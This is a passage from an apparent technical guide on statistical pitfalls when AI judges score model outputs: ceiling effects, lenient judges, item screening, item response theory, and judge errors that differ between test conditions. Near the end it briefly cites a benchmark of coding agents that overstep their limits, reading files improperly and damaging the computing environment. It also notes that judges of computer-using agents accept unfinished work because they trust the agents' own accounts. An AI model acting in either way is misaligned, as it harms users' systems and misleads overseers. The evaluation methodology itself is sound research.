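The uncorrected pass rate is 20 percentage points lower with the system prompt. But the judge passes 55% of responses that contain no warning signs, so most of the responses that passed with the system prompt could contain none. If we take the judge's sensitivity as 95% and its specificity as 45%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives estimated true rates of about 13% with the system prompt and 63% without it, a loss of 50 points.

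This estimate is provisional. Edited responses that keep all the surrounding text are harder to judge than many natural omissions, so the judge's real specificity may be higher. With 100 deletions, the 55% also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the true figure were 45%, the corrected rates would be 30% and 70%. That gap would still be twice the observed one, which is reason enough to have people label item 3 in both conditions before deciding that the system prompt is safe.

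## Scores that bunch at the top of the scale

Credit for missing content pushes scores up. When scores are so close to the maximum that real differences in quality show up only slightly or not at all, this is called a ceiling effect. Scores may be this high because the responses are good, because the rubric items are too easy or rarely apply, or because the judge is lenient. The averages look alike in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

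### How a ceiling shrinks a difference

Suppose that in the running example every response passes seven of the ten items in both conditions. The model always answers the question, suggests a next step and avoids false claims (items 1, 4 and 5), while the four conditional items never apply but count as met. On the other three items, which cover the likely cause, the warning signs and overconfident diagnosis, the system prompt raises the pass rate from 50% to 70%. The whole score then rises from 0.85 to 0.91:

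$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.85 \qquad 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0.91$$

A gain of 20 percentage points on the items that could change appears as 6 points on the whole score.

Averaging diluted a real change in this way when *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored models on nine qualities of emotional support, each from 1 to 10. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, but the average of all nine fell by only 0.32.

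Items that every response passes shrink the difference in scores and the noise by the same factor, so they don't make the difference harder to detect statistically. However, a reader may dismiss a difference of 6 points as trivial. Items that nearly every response passes do make the difference harder to detect, because they add noise without adding to the difference. If the seven easy items had a pass rate of 95% in both conditions, the developer would need about 48% more prompts to detect the same effect, assuming that the items pass or fail independently.

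A lenient judge hides more of the difference between conditions. In the extreme case that Lee and colleagues describe, the judge passes everything, so the measured pass rate is 100% whatever the true rate. Suppose instead that the judge passes every response that meets an item and half of those that don't. On the three items that can change, true pass rates of 50% and 70% become 75% and 85%, so the gain in the overall score falls from 6 points to 3. Detecting the smaller gain would take about 2.7 times as many prompts as with a perfect judge.

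A ceiling can also make an instruction seem to help only the weaker of two models. Suppose a new instruction raises the weaker model's pass rate on an item from 50% to 70%, and the stronger model's from 95% to 97.8%. With 100 prompts, the stronger model's gain of 2.8 points is about the size of its standard error, so the developer would probably report no effect. Yet the instruction multiplied the odds of passing by about 2.3 for both models and removed 40% of the weaker model's failures and 56% of the stronger model's. The stronger model had less to gain on this item, but only harder items could show whether it makes less use of the instruction.

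### Finding the cause

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an audit of 56 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated if the top model leads the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. This rule is easy to apply but doesn't show why the gap is small, since a benchmark on which every model scored 30% would also meet it. With only two conditions, the share of responses that get full marks is a better warning sign.

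To find the cause, a developer can have a person apply the same rubric to a sample, have people compare responses without the rubric, and give the judge some deliberately worse responses:

| Cause | Person using the rubric | People comparing without it | Judge's scores for worse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | High scores | Little difference | Clearly lower |
| Easy or inapplicable items | High scores | Clear differences | Still high |
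| Lenient judge | Lower scores | Often clear differences | Still high |

Scores can bunch at the top because failures are rare, because a judge scores generously, or both. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), five judges scored AI agents on five qualities. Compliance with company policy got the highest scores because violations were rare. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, also gave higher average scores than the other four on every quality.

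### Good responses and easy items

The clearest evidence that test material can cause a ceiling comes from Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. They compared nine ways of prompting a judge, using four judges and 27 languages. Most of the texts were human-written references, and scores for answers to questions and for reference translations averaged above 4.5 out of 5. This left little room for the prompting methods to differ. They then had three of the judges score real output from AI systems:

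| Judge | Mean score, reference texts | Mean score, system outputs | Standard deviation, reference texts | Standard deviation, system outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |

These judges could use the lower part of the scale, so the scores probably bunched mostly because the reference texts were good. The wider spread doesn't prove that the judges gave low scores to the right outputs.

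*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) reports scores near the top of the scale from tests to choose a summarisation model at the software company ServiceNow. A judge scored eight models' summaries of 445 contracts, and all eight averages for avoiding invented content rounded to 1.00. On the same measure, five models averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 on public collections of scientific papers, government reports and patents. Professionals then translated text from internal screenshots and the judge's prompts into nine languages, and every average across those languages and English was between 9.95 and 10.

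The scores may bunch at the top largely because the summaries were faithful. When a language model checked the contract summaries fact by fact, it found 95% to 100% of the facts faithful to the source, although no person confirmed this. The judge's completeness scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, so they had not reached a ceiling. They also ranked the same models highest and lowest as a count of the facts each summary covered. A team could therefore still have used completeness to choose between the models.

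Fahimi and colleagues propose new scores with a wider spread, but they have not tested whether these scores match human preferences. A wide spread can come from judge errors. When five models had to summarize several documents in 100 words, their scores for not making things up fell to between 3.6 and 7.0, because the judge treated omitted details as unsupported claims.

Rubrics can also become too easy during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined 32,653 groups of responses, each group answering one prompt. In 75.4% of the groups every response scored at least 0.8, and in 24.5% all the scores were identical, which gives the model nothing to learn from. The paper attributes nearly all the identical scores to rubrics on which every response met every item. The scores alone can't establish this, because a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

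When scores bunch at the top of the scale, it can be hard to tell whether the rubric is poor or the judge is lenient. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared lessons designed by a single AI agent, a sequence of agents with separate roles, and a group of agents that discussed one another's drafts. The judge gave all 120 lessons full marks on two of the four criteria, and for any given model the three systems' totals differed by at most 0.7 points out of 11. But in written comments, 20 teachers favoured the discussion group's lessons as more creative and ready to use.

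The teachers' scores on the same rubric also bunched near the top, averaging 10.05 for the discussion group, 9.55 for the single agent and 9.05 for the sequence. The rubric is therefore a likely cause, since none of its four criteria covered creativity or readiness for the classroom. The judge may also have been lenient. It gave every lesson full marks on two criteria, including active learning, the only criterion on which the teachers' scores differed significantly between systems. This evidence is modest, because the teachers agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, though agreement is hard to interpret when nearly all scores are high.

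### Lenient judges

The strongest evidence for leniency comes from giving different judges the same wrong answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected nine AI-written solutions to each of 70 research-level mathematics problems. Human reviewers had confirmed that four of each nine were correct and five were wrong. Two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores widely on a scale from 1 to 10, while two Qwen3 judges' scores clustered near 10. The quality of the solutions can't explain that clustering, since more than half were wrong.

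The bunching affected ranking less than might be expected. With ties counted as half, a correct solution outscored a wrong one 69.5% of the time with the larger Qwen3 judge and 71.4% with the larger GPT-OSS judge. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times per solution, and averaging those runs can preserve small differences, such as 9.9 against 9.6. A developer who runs the judge once would probably get many more ties.

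Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found such ties in a test of 12 open-weight judges. The judges separately scored a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10. These averages alone don't prove that the judges were lenient, because a rejected response can still be good. But on a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of the pairs where GPT-4 preferred one.

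Judges of AI agents often accept unfinished work. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate computers and found that the judges wrongly accepted three tasks for every one they wrongly rejected. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. The ratio also depends on how many of the tasks had failed.

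Lenient judges don't always push scores to the top of the scale. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored responses higher than human experts did, but the experts' average was only 36%. Judges can also be harsher than humans. On a set of essays marked for grammar, vocabulary and four other traits, Rao and Callison-Burch found that at least 96.9% of each judge's errors were scores below the human label. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. Scores that bunch in the middle also hide differences, and the average can still look ordinary, so a developer should check the spread too.

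### Dropping or down-weighting easy items

If most items are too easy, a developer can drop them. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, started with 3,687 items that its judges scored consistently and dropped the 1,087 that did not separate the products. In the running example, dropping the seven items that every response passes would restore the full 20-point gain. But it would also remove the check for false medical claims, which a later system prompt might cause.

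Down-weighting keeps such checks in the rubric. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial spreadsheets, gives less weight to nine of its 129 criteria because they separate agents poorly. It also fixes the total weight of each category, so reducing the weight of one criterion only moves weight to others in the same category. Suppose a category is worth 20% of the score and has four equal criteria. If one gets a quarter of its usual weight, its share falls from 5% to 1.5%, and each of the others rises to 6.2%. Scores from either method are no longer comparable with scores from the full rubric, so the developer should report both sets of scores.

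It is better to write harder items from the start. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that a model should fail about half of a rubric's items, which leaves room for improvement. But an item that the model always fails separates two conditions no better than one it always passes.

A stricter total, which counts only responses that meet every criterion, also lowers the scores. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, reports that the best of 25 models met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations and the median model in 2.3%, far less often than one would expect from their weighted scores. If a response must meet ten independent items, raising each pass rate from 95% to 97% raises the share of perfect responses from 60% to 74%. The gain grows from 2 points to 14, but the noise grows by a slightly larger factor, so the effect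 is no easier to detect. The stricter total also treats a trivial omission the same as a dangerous one.

### Screening for items that separate systems

Schools and testing companies have long screened questions for discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Anand screened whole prompts this way, rather than rubric items. In a pilot with 15 systems, the variance between systems rose from 0.0027 to 0.6958 with screening. The pilot was small, and the screened and unscreened prompt sets differed in size, so Anand relies only on the direction and rough size of the change.

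For the main study, GPT-4.1 scored five systems on 71 candidate prompts, and Anand kept the 38 on which the scores varied most. The variance between systems was 0.456 on the prompts used from this set, about ten times the 0.044 on MT-Bench. But screening also increased disagreement about the order of the systems. The smallest detectable difference was 1.77 times the standard deviation between systems, better than MT-Bench's 2.67 but worse than Arena-Hard's 1.57.

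Screening can also favor prompts that reveal the wrong kind of difference. In Anand's study, differences between prompt configurations of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, but 0% on the screened prompts. A developer who wants to test a system prompt should therefore screen with responses generated with different system prompts, not different models.

A language model can't reliably screen items by reading them. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) asked 42 models to estimate how well reading-comprehension questions would separate stronger students from weaker ones, and these direct estimates were unreliable. Having the models answer the questions and analysing their answers worked better, but the rank correlation with the real values was still only 0.231. Rubric items might differ from questions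 written for students, but a developer should expect to need pilot responses.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which testing organisations use to analyse exams, estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination together with the quality of each response. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, model the probability that response $j$ passes item $i$ as

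$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_i(z_j - b_i)\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the quality of the response, $b_i$ is the difficulty of the item, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response whose quality equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how quickly the chance of passing rises with quality.

The model also gives the information that an item provides about quality:

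$$I_i(z_j) = a_i^2\,\frac{\varphi(u)^2}{P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})} \qquad u = a_i(z_j-b_i)$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. With a discrimination of 1, an item provides 0.64 units of information about responses that pass it half the time, 0.22 about those that pass 95% of the time, and 0.07 about those that pass 99% of the time. One item at the right level is therefore worth about nine that almost every response passes.

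Yazdani and colleagues used the estimated quality as a training reward in place of the weighted sum. This raised the share of items the trained model met by an average of 1.7 percentage points across four datasets. When they judged only the most informative half of the items, the result was within 0.1 points of ordinary training on the full rubric. Each set-up had only one training run. Estimating discrimination barely improved predictions of a withheld verdict. The full model scored 79.5%, and a version that gave every item the same discrimination scored 79.4% (50% is chance).

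The model assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality. In the running example, a single estimate would hide the trade-off between caution about diagnosis and catching warning signs.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) extends the approach to judges that give scores on a scale. Each score has a threshold, the quality at which the judge starts to give that score or a higher one. A lenient judge has a low threshold for the top score, so it gives that score to responses that differ widely in quality, and no later calculation on the scores can separate them.

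### Getting finer scores from the judge

The probabilities behind a judge's score may still contain a difference that the score itself hides. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and Girrbach and colleagues averaged the scores using these probabilities as weights:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

If the judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 10, that response scores 9.4. If another has a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of an 8, it scores 8.6. A judge that always wrote its most likely score would give both a 9.

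Such methods raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary ten-point scores with ties broken at random. They require access to the judge's probabilities. One specialised judge, Prometheus, failed because it didn't follow the new prompt. Using the probability of "yes" to a single question about quality worked less well for rating individual responses, because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

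A wider scale is simpler but less dependable. When Girrbach and colleagues replaced a five-point scale with a ten-point one, ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1% of pairs for Llama 70B. Correct preferences rose by 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.3. But for Qwen2.5 70B, correct preferences rose by only 3.2 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.4, so most of the broken ties became wrong preferences.

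A reference answer can help when the judge has too little guidance. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that judges without a rubric gave every answer much the same mark. On five questions that separated the writers, giving the judge only the official answer restored the full spread, with a reliability of 0.888 compared with 0.880 for the complete rubric. A reference answer didn't help with essays, whose marks stayed close together however much guidance the judge had.

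### Choosing items on the same data

Dropping or screening items can create a false result if the developer uses the responses being compared to choose the items. Suppose a rubric has 40 independent items, each with a true pass rate of 50% in both conditions, and each condition has 100 responses. The two measured pass rates on an item will typically differ by about 7 points by chance alone. If the developer keeps the ten items with the largest differences and runs an ordinary significance test on them, the result will be significant about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

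The same selection exaggerates real effects. Huang and colleagues tested 40 candidate qualities for their emotional-support rubric and found that gains on the data used for selection overstated the benefit about eightfold. On new data, no added quality separated the models better than the seven they had already chosen.

The simplest protection is to choose the items on one set of prompts and compare the conditions on another, though this leaves fewer prompts for the comparison. If every prompt has its own rubric, the developer can instead choose items using earlier responses to the same prompts from similar conditions. A third option is to drop items by their pass rate across both conditions combined, which removes easy items without favouring those that happened to separate the two conditions.

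## When the judge errs differently in the two conditions

Choosing rubric items on one set of prompts and comparing the conditions on another removes one source of false differences, but it doesn't help if the judge is more accurate on one condition's responses than on the other's.

Equal errors are fairly harmless. Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions, and let $D$ be the true difference in the share of responses that meet an item. On average, the observed difference is then

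$$\hat D = J\,D$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. A judge that is better than guessing therefore gets the sign right on average but makes the difference look smaller. In the earlier example about missing warning signs, $J$ was 0.40, and a true loss of 50 percentage points appeared as a loss of 20.

### How a small change in accuracy can reverse a result

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) asks when a company can release a change to an AI product without first testing it on users. Part of the answer is a formula for what happens when the judge's accuracy differs between the old and new versions.

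In the running example, let the subscript 1 mean "with the system prompt" and 0 "without it", and let $\theta$ be the true pass rate on an item. Write $\Delta Se$ and $\Delta Sp$ for the changes in the judge's sensitivity and specificity when the developer adds the system prompt. The judge's pass rate with the system prompt is

$$\theta_1 Se_1 + (1-\theta_1)(1-Sp_1) = J_0\,\theta_1 + (1-Sp_0) + \theta_1\,\Delta Se - (1-\theta_1)\,\Delta Sp$$

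Without it, the pass rate is $J_0\,\theta_0 + (1-Sp_0)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\hat D = J_0\,D + \theta_1\,\Delta Se - (1-\theta_1)\,\Delta Sp$$

The first term is the true difference, shrunk as before. The other two are bias, and they don't depend on whether the system prompt improved anything.

In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, so $J_0$ is 0.85. The new version raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. If the new version's style lowers the judge's sensitivity by 3 points, the observed difference is 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.65 × 3.0, or −0.25 points, so the real improvement appears as a slight decline.

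The formula also covers other kinds of change:

| Change in the judge on the new version | Bias (points) | Observed difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.70 |
| Sensitivity falls by 3 | −1.95 | −0.25 |
| Specificity falls by 3 | +1.05 | +2.75 |
| Both fall by 3 (less accurate) | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Sensitivity falls by 3, specificity rises by 3 (stricter) | −3.00 | −1.30 |
| Sensitivity rises by 3, specificity falls by 3 (more lenient) | +3.00 | +4.70 |

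A shift towards strictness or leniency distorts the comparison more than an equal loss of accuracy on both kinds of response, because the two biases add up instead of partly cancelling. The shift also leaves $J$ at exactly 0.85, so a developer who compared only $J$ between the versions would miss it.

Changes in specificity matter most when few responses meet an item. In the warning-signs example, only about 13% of responses with the system prompt listed the signs. That calculation assumed the judge had a specificity of 45% in both conditions. If cautious, general wording had reduced specificity to 25% with the system prompt, the true loss of 50 points would have appeared as a loss of 2.5 points.

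Using more tasks doesn't correct this bias. Schultzberg considers a true improvement of 1.6 points from a base of 60%, with the same 3-point loss of sensitivity and 1,000 tasks per condition. The observed difference has the wrong sign 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks per condition, the same calculation gives about 99%, because random variation is now rarely large enough to offset the bias.

A developer who knows only that neither error rate changed by more than some amount $\bar\eta$ can still give a range for the true difference:

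$$\frac{\hat D - \bar\eta}{J_0} \le D \le \frac{\hat D + \bar\eta}{J_0}$$

With an observed −0.25 points and a limit of 3 points, the true difference could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

### Sharing one set of human labels

Human labels can correct the judge's scores, but they are expensive. A developer who already has labels for the old model's responses may be tempted to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from those and apply them to the new model too. Fiedler shows what this does to a comparison. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, sharing the labels makes the specificity terms cancel, which leaves

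$$\hat D_{\text{shared}} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{J_{\text{shared}}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the judge's pass rates for the two models. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign. If unequal judge error has already reversed the result, the shared correction makes the wrong answer bigger.

In Fiedler's simulations, one model was 5 points more accurate than the other. When the judge's J was 0.30 for one model and 0.60 for the other, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true difference than the raw difference was. Even when J differed by only 0.05, the shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true difference too often at moderate values of J. At that gap, PPI++ with separate labels for each model produced intervals with coverage close to the intended 95%.

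The clearest real case adds a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to the earlier test on MMLU-Pro biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge. Qwen answered 71.8% of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6%, a true lead of 0.048 for Gemma. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's responses only:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
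| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The judge's J was 0.382 for Qwen and 0.094 for Gemma. Dividing −0.127 by 0.382 gives the shared estimate of −0.33, which looks precise but has the wrong sign. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models, and got the sign right. But its interval lies entirely above the true lead, so it doesn't fully fix the problem when the judge is this poor.

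The judge's error rates differed mostly in sensitivity. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, while specificity was 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma. With these figures, Schultzberg's formula predicts an observed difference of about −0.16, close to the raw −0.127. Fiedler asked the judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key records only whether the final answer was right. Some of the gap may therefore not be error in the ordinary sense, since Gemma may have reached more of its correct answers through weak reasoning.

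Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, and treats a clear difference as a strong warning against sharing labels. Finding no clear difference is weak reassurance. On engineering questions, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.245 to 0.038). Yet the judge was more lenient towards Gemma, with slightly higher sensitivity and a specificity of 63.7%, compared with 79.6% for Qwen. The difference in specificity was clearly not zero. Gemma's true lead was 0.012, but the raw scores gave 0.093 and the shared correction gave 0.208. A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J.

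A comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, the judge's scores were 39 points too high for both models, yet the raw difference of 0.025 almost matched the true difference of 0.026. With a J of 0.14 to 0.18, the raw difference should have been less than 0.005 if the judge had the same error rates for both models. Its error rates differed, and this happened to add the rest of the difference.

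### A judge that doesn't know the condition

Hiding the condition from the judge is a common safeguard, but an audit in *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) suggests that it leaves a lot of room for bias. Gulaya develops software that turns a person's writings into a description of how that person reasons, and tested whether the description helps a model predict what the person would do. The test subjects were 14 people who had written autobiographies long ago. Five judges compared each prediction with a passage that the model had not received, and scored it from 1 to 5. They didn't know which condition a prediction came from. Scores averaged 0.89 points higher when the model received the description and a list of facts about the person than when it received no context.

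The rubric called for a score of 1 for any response that refused to predict, but of the 192 refusals Gulaya checked, 9.4% had average scores of 2 or more, and 3.1% had 3 or more. Refusals that recited related facts were especially likely to get extra credit. The correlation between length and score was 0.60 in the no-context baseline, 0.14 with the description alone, and close to zero when the model had the facts. Gulaya's explanation is that a model with no information pads its answer with hedges, loosely related facts and offers to clarify the question, and the judges mistake this for substance. If so, the extra credit for refusals and for length raises the baseline more than the other conditions, and the true gain is larger than 0.89.

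That conclusion is plausible but less secure than Gulaya suggests. A correlation of 0.60 doesn't prove that padding earns points, because the baseline mixes refusals, which deserve a 1, with real attempts, which may be both longer and better. The audit also found evidence of the opposite bias. Refusals scored 0.21 to 0.23 points higher when the model had retrieved facts from a memory system than when it had no context, whether or not the refusal quoted those facts. The average refusal in the check scored 1.27 instead of 1, so even if every baseline response had been a refusal, correcting the baseline scores would add only about 0.27 points to the gain. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the net direction of the bias is uncertain.

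The extra credit also depended on which model wrote the refusal. The judge gave a score of 2 or more to 14.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals and 26.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, apparently because Sonnet offered a plausible account before declining to predict. Removing the label from a response doesn't remove its style, which a new system prompt often changes.

### Running a controlled comparison

In a good design, the developer keeps everything except the condition the same, including the prompts, the rubric, and the judge's exact version, instructions, scale and settings. The developer then measures the judge's errors in each condition.

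Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, show why the settings must stay fixed. They had ten models judge 600 answers to hard exam questions against a reference answer, with three levels of detail in the judge's instructions and two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly changed with the instructions. But the share of a judge's errors that were false passes, which they call leniency, fell from 81.3% with the shortest instructions to 52.4% with the longest.

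This is a change in the mix of errors, so its effect on the pass rate is much smaller than 28.9 points. If 3.5% of verdicts are wrong, the shortest instructions inflate the pass rate by about 2.2 points and the longest by about 0.2. A developer who improved the judge's instructions after scoring one condition would therefore create a false difference of about 2 points, as large as the true improvement in Schultzberg's example. The effect could easily be larger for a judge with no reference answer, which is likely to make more errors. (The labels that Vaugrante and Hagendorff treat as the truth also come partly from agreement among the judges, which may make the judges look more accurate than they are.)

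Changing the judge model moved leniency by up to 56.1 points, but lowering reasoning effort from medium to low barely changed accuracy or leniency. In a separate test of how judges rated the toxicity of sentences, changing the numerical scale shifted the average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, mostly because judges gave higher ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

Fixed instructions can still suit one condition better than the other, so the developer should refine them on practice responses from both. The judge should then score the two conditions in the same period and in random order, because providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name.

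The judge should see the user's message, the response and the rubric, but no file name, condition label or system prompt that reveals where the response came from. The software that runs the judge can also affect the conditions differently. Anand reports that a length limit cut off about 15% of responses, which penalised wordier systems. In the running example, such a limit would mostly cut off responses written without the instruction to be brief. Some of Anand's judges also returned nothing when their own length limit was too low. A developer should count truncated responses and missing verdicts separately for each condition.

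#### Repeated runs

The model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the developer should sample several responses per prompt in each condition. Having the judge score some responses more than once shows how much of the noise in the scores comes from the judge.

Repeat runs show how consistent a judge is only if the judge produces a new answer each time. Anand called the judges through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to the model providers. At first, 99.8% of the repeat runs returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, so the judges seemed perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because the copies had the same identifiers as the earlier answers. The developer should turn off such caching and check that every repeat has a new identifier.

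For every fixed number of calls that Anand examined, adding prompts and judges worked better than repeating the scoring, so the scoring can be repeated on a sample of responses rather than all of them. Fewer than a quarter of the papers Anand audited stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

#### Analysing the differences by prompt

The two conditions answer the same prompts, and some prompts are harder than others. The analysis should therefore start with one difference per prompt. For prompt $k$, let $d_k$ be the average score with the system prompt minus the average without it, over all responses and repeat runs. With $n$ prompts,

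$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k \qquad SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each condition and a correlation of 0.7 between conditions across 100 prompts. The 95% interval for the difference is then ±0.04. If the developer ignored the pairing, it would be ±0.07.

The prompt is the unit because responses to the same prompt resemble each other, as do repeated verdicts on the same response. If the developer scored each response five times and counted the scores as 500 independent results per condition, the interval would shrink by more than half with no new prompts. Prompts that are variants of one question should also count as one unit.

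This interval describes the difference according to one judge. Anand found that resampling only the prompts gave intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow for a conclusion meant to hold with other judges.

#### Comparing a condition with itself

One can check the whole procedure by generating a second set of responses under the same condition and comparing the two sets as if their conditions differed. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero about 5% of the time. Anand did this with 12 systems and found a false-positive rate of 2.5%. A rate much higher than 5% would suggest that the interval is too narrow, or that something else changed between the runs, such as the judge's version.

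This test can't detect whether the judge errs differently in the two conditions. When two sets of responses are written in the same style, the judge scores both too high or too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the difference. A developer can pass this test and still get the wrong sign for the difference between two real conditions.

#### Labelling responses from both conditions

The remaining step is to have people label a random sample of responses from each condition, using the judge's rubric and without knowing which condition each response came from. The developer can then apply PPI++ to each condition separately, or estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each condition and use them to correct both pass rates. Schultzberg notes that separate estimates remove the bias, and that when they are too rough for a full correction, confidence intervals for the changes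 in sensitivity and specificity can be used to set the limit $\bar\eta$.

Estimates of how much the judge's sensitivity and specificity change between conditions will usually be rough. If sensitivity is about 0.90 and people have labelled 100 responses that truly meet the criterion in each condition, the 95% margin on the change in sensitivity is about 9 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take nearly 900 such responses per condition. A sample of 100 would reveal a gap like the 24 points in Fiedler's biology case, but it can't confirm that a 2-point improvement is real. If the developer can rule out only changes larger than 9 points in sensitivity and specificity, the observed difference must exceed 9 points before the developer can trust its sign in the worst case.

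### When an improved prompt makes answers worse

A surprising decline can also be real. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompts of two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and counted how many of 30 cases per task passed every check:

| Task | Qwen, original | Qwen, with rules | Llama, original | Llama, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 4 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
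| Answering from sources, with citations | 26 | 9 | 19 | 22 |
| Following instructions on format and refusals | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 39 | 44 |

The rules made Qwen much better at extraction and much worse at answering with citations, but its total barely changed. The same rules slightly improved Llama's answers with citations. A developer who tested only one task, or looked only at the total, would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Clashing instructions may explain only part of Qwen's decline on answers with citations. When Commey used guidance that explicitly preserved each task's requirements, Qwen scored 21 on that task, still below the original 26.

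The test was small, with one run per case and many cases built from templates, but the drop from 26 to 9 is too large to dismiss as noise. Simple programs judged the responses instead of a language model. They checked, for example, whether the output was valid JSON or contained a citation marker, so the same text always got the same verdict.

Even a fixed program can be less accurate in one condition. Commey's checks looked for certain markers and expected words, but did not test whether the source supported the answer. If the rules led Qwen to cite its sources in a different style, some of the 17 lost passes would be due only to format. Someone would have to read the newly failed answers to find out.

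## What agreement with human raters shows

Many studies report that their judge agreed with people on some sample, often more than 90% of the time, instead of labelling responses from both conditions. The strength of this evidence depends on what the sample contained and how people labelled it.

### High agreement on items that nearly always pass

Suppose a person and a judge each check 1,000 responses against one item. Each passes 95% of the responses, and they agree on 92%:

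| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Person fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The judge catches only 10 of the 50 real failures, or one in five. A judge that passed everything without reading it would agree with the person 95% of the time. Kappa exposes the problem. At these pass rates, chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.16$$

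Youden's J is also 0.16, so if a new system prompt removed every failure, the judge's pass rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points instead of 5. Norman and colleagues call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation", and here it is 0.76.

Similar agreement can mean something different when failures are common. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, reports 95.7% agreement on rubric items, with a kappa of 0.89. If the judge and the human raters passed items at similar rates, these figures imply that the less common verdict, whether pass or fail, made up about a quarter of the total, so the judge had many chances to get it wrong.

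Kappa can be very low even when agreement is high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, a model judge and human raters gave the form of a summary the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 on damage to the computing environment, where violations were rare. Both papers attribute this to the "kappa paradox". When nearly every case belongs to one category, the agreement expected by chance is so high that a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or below.

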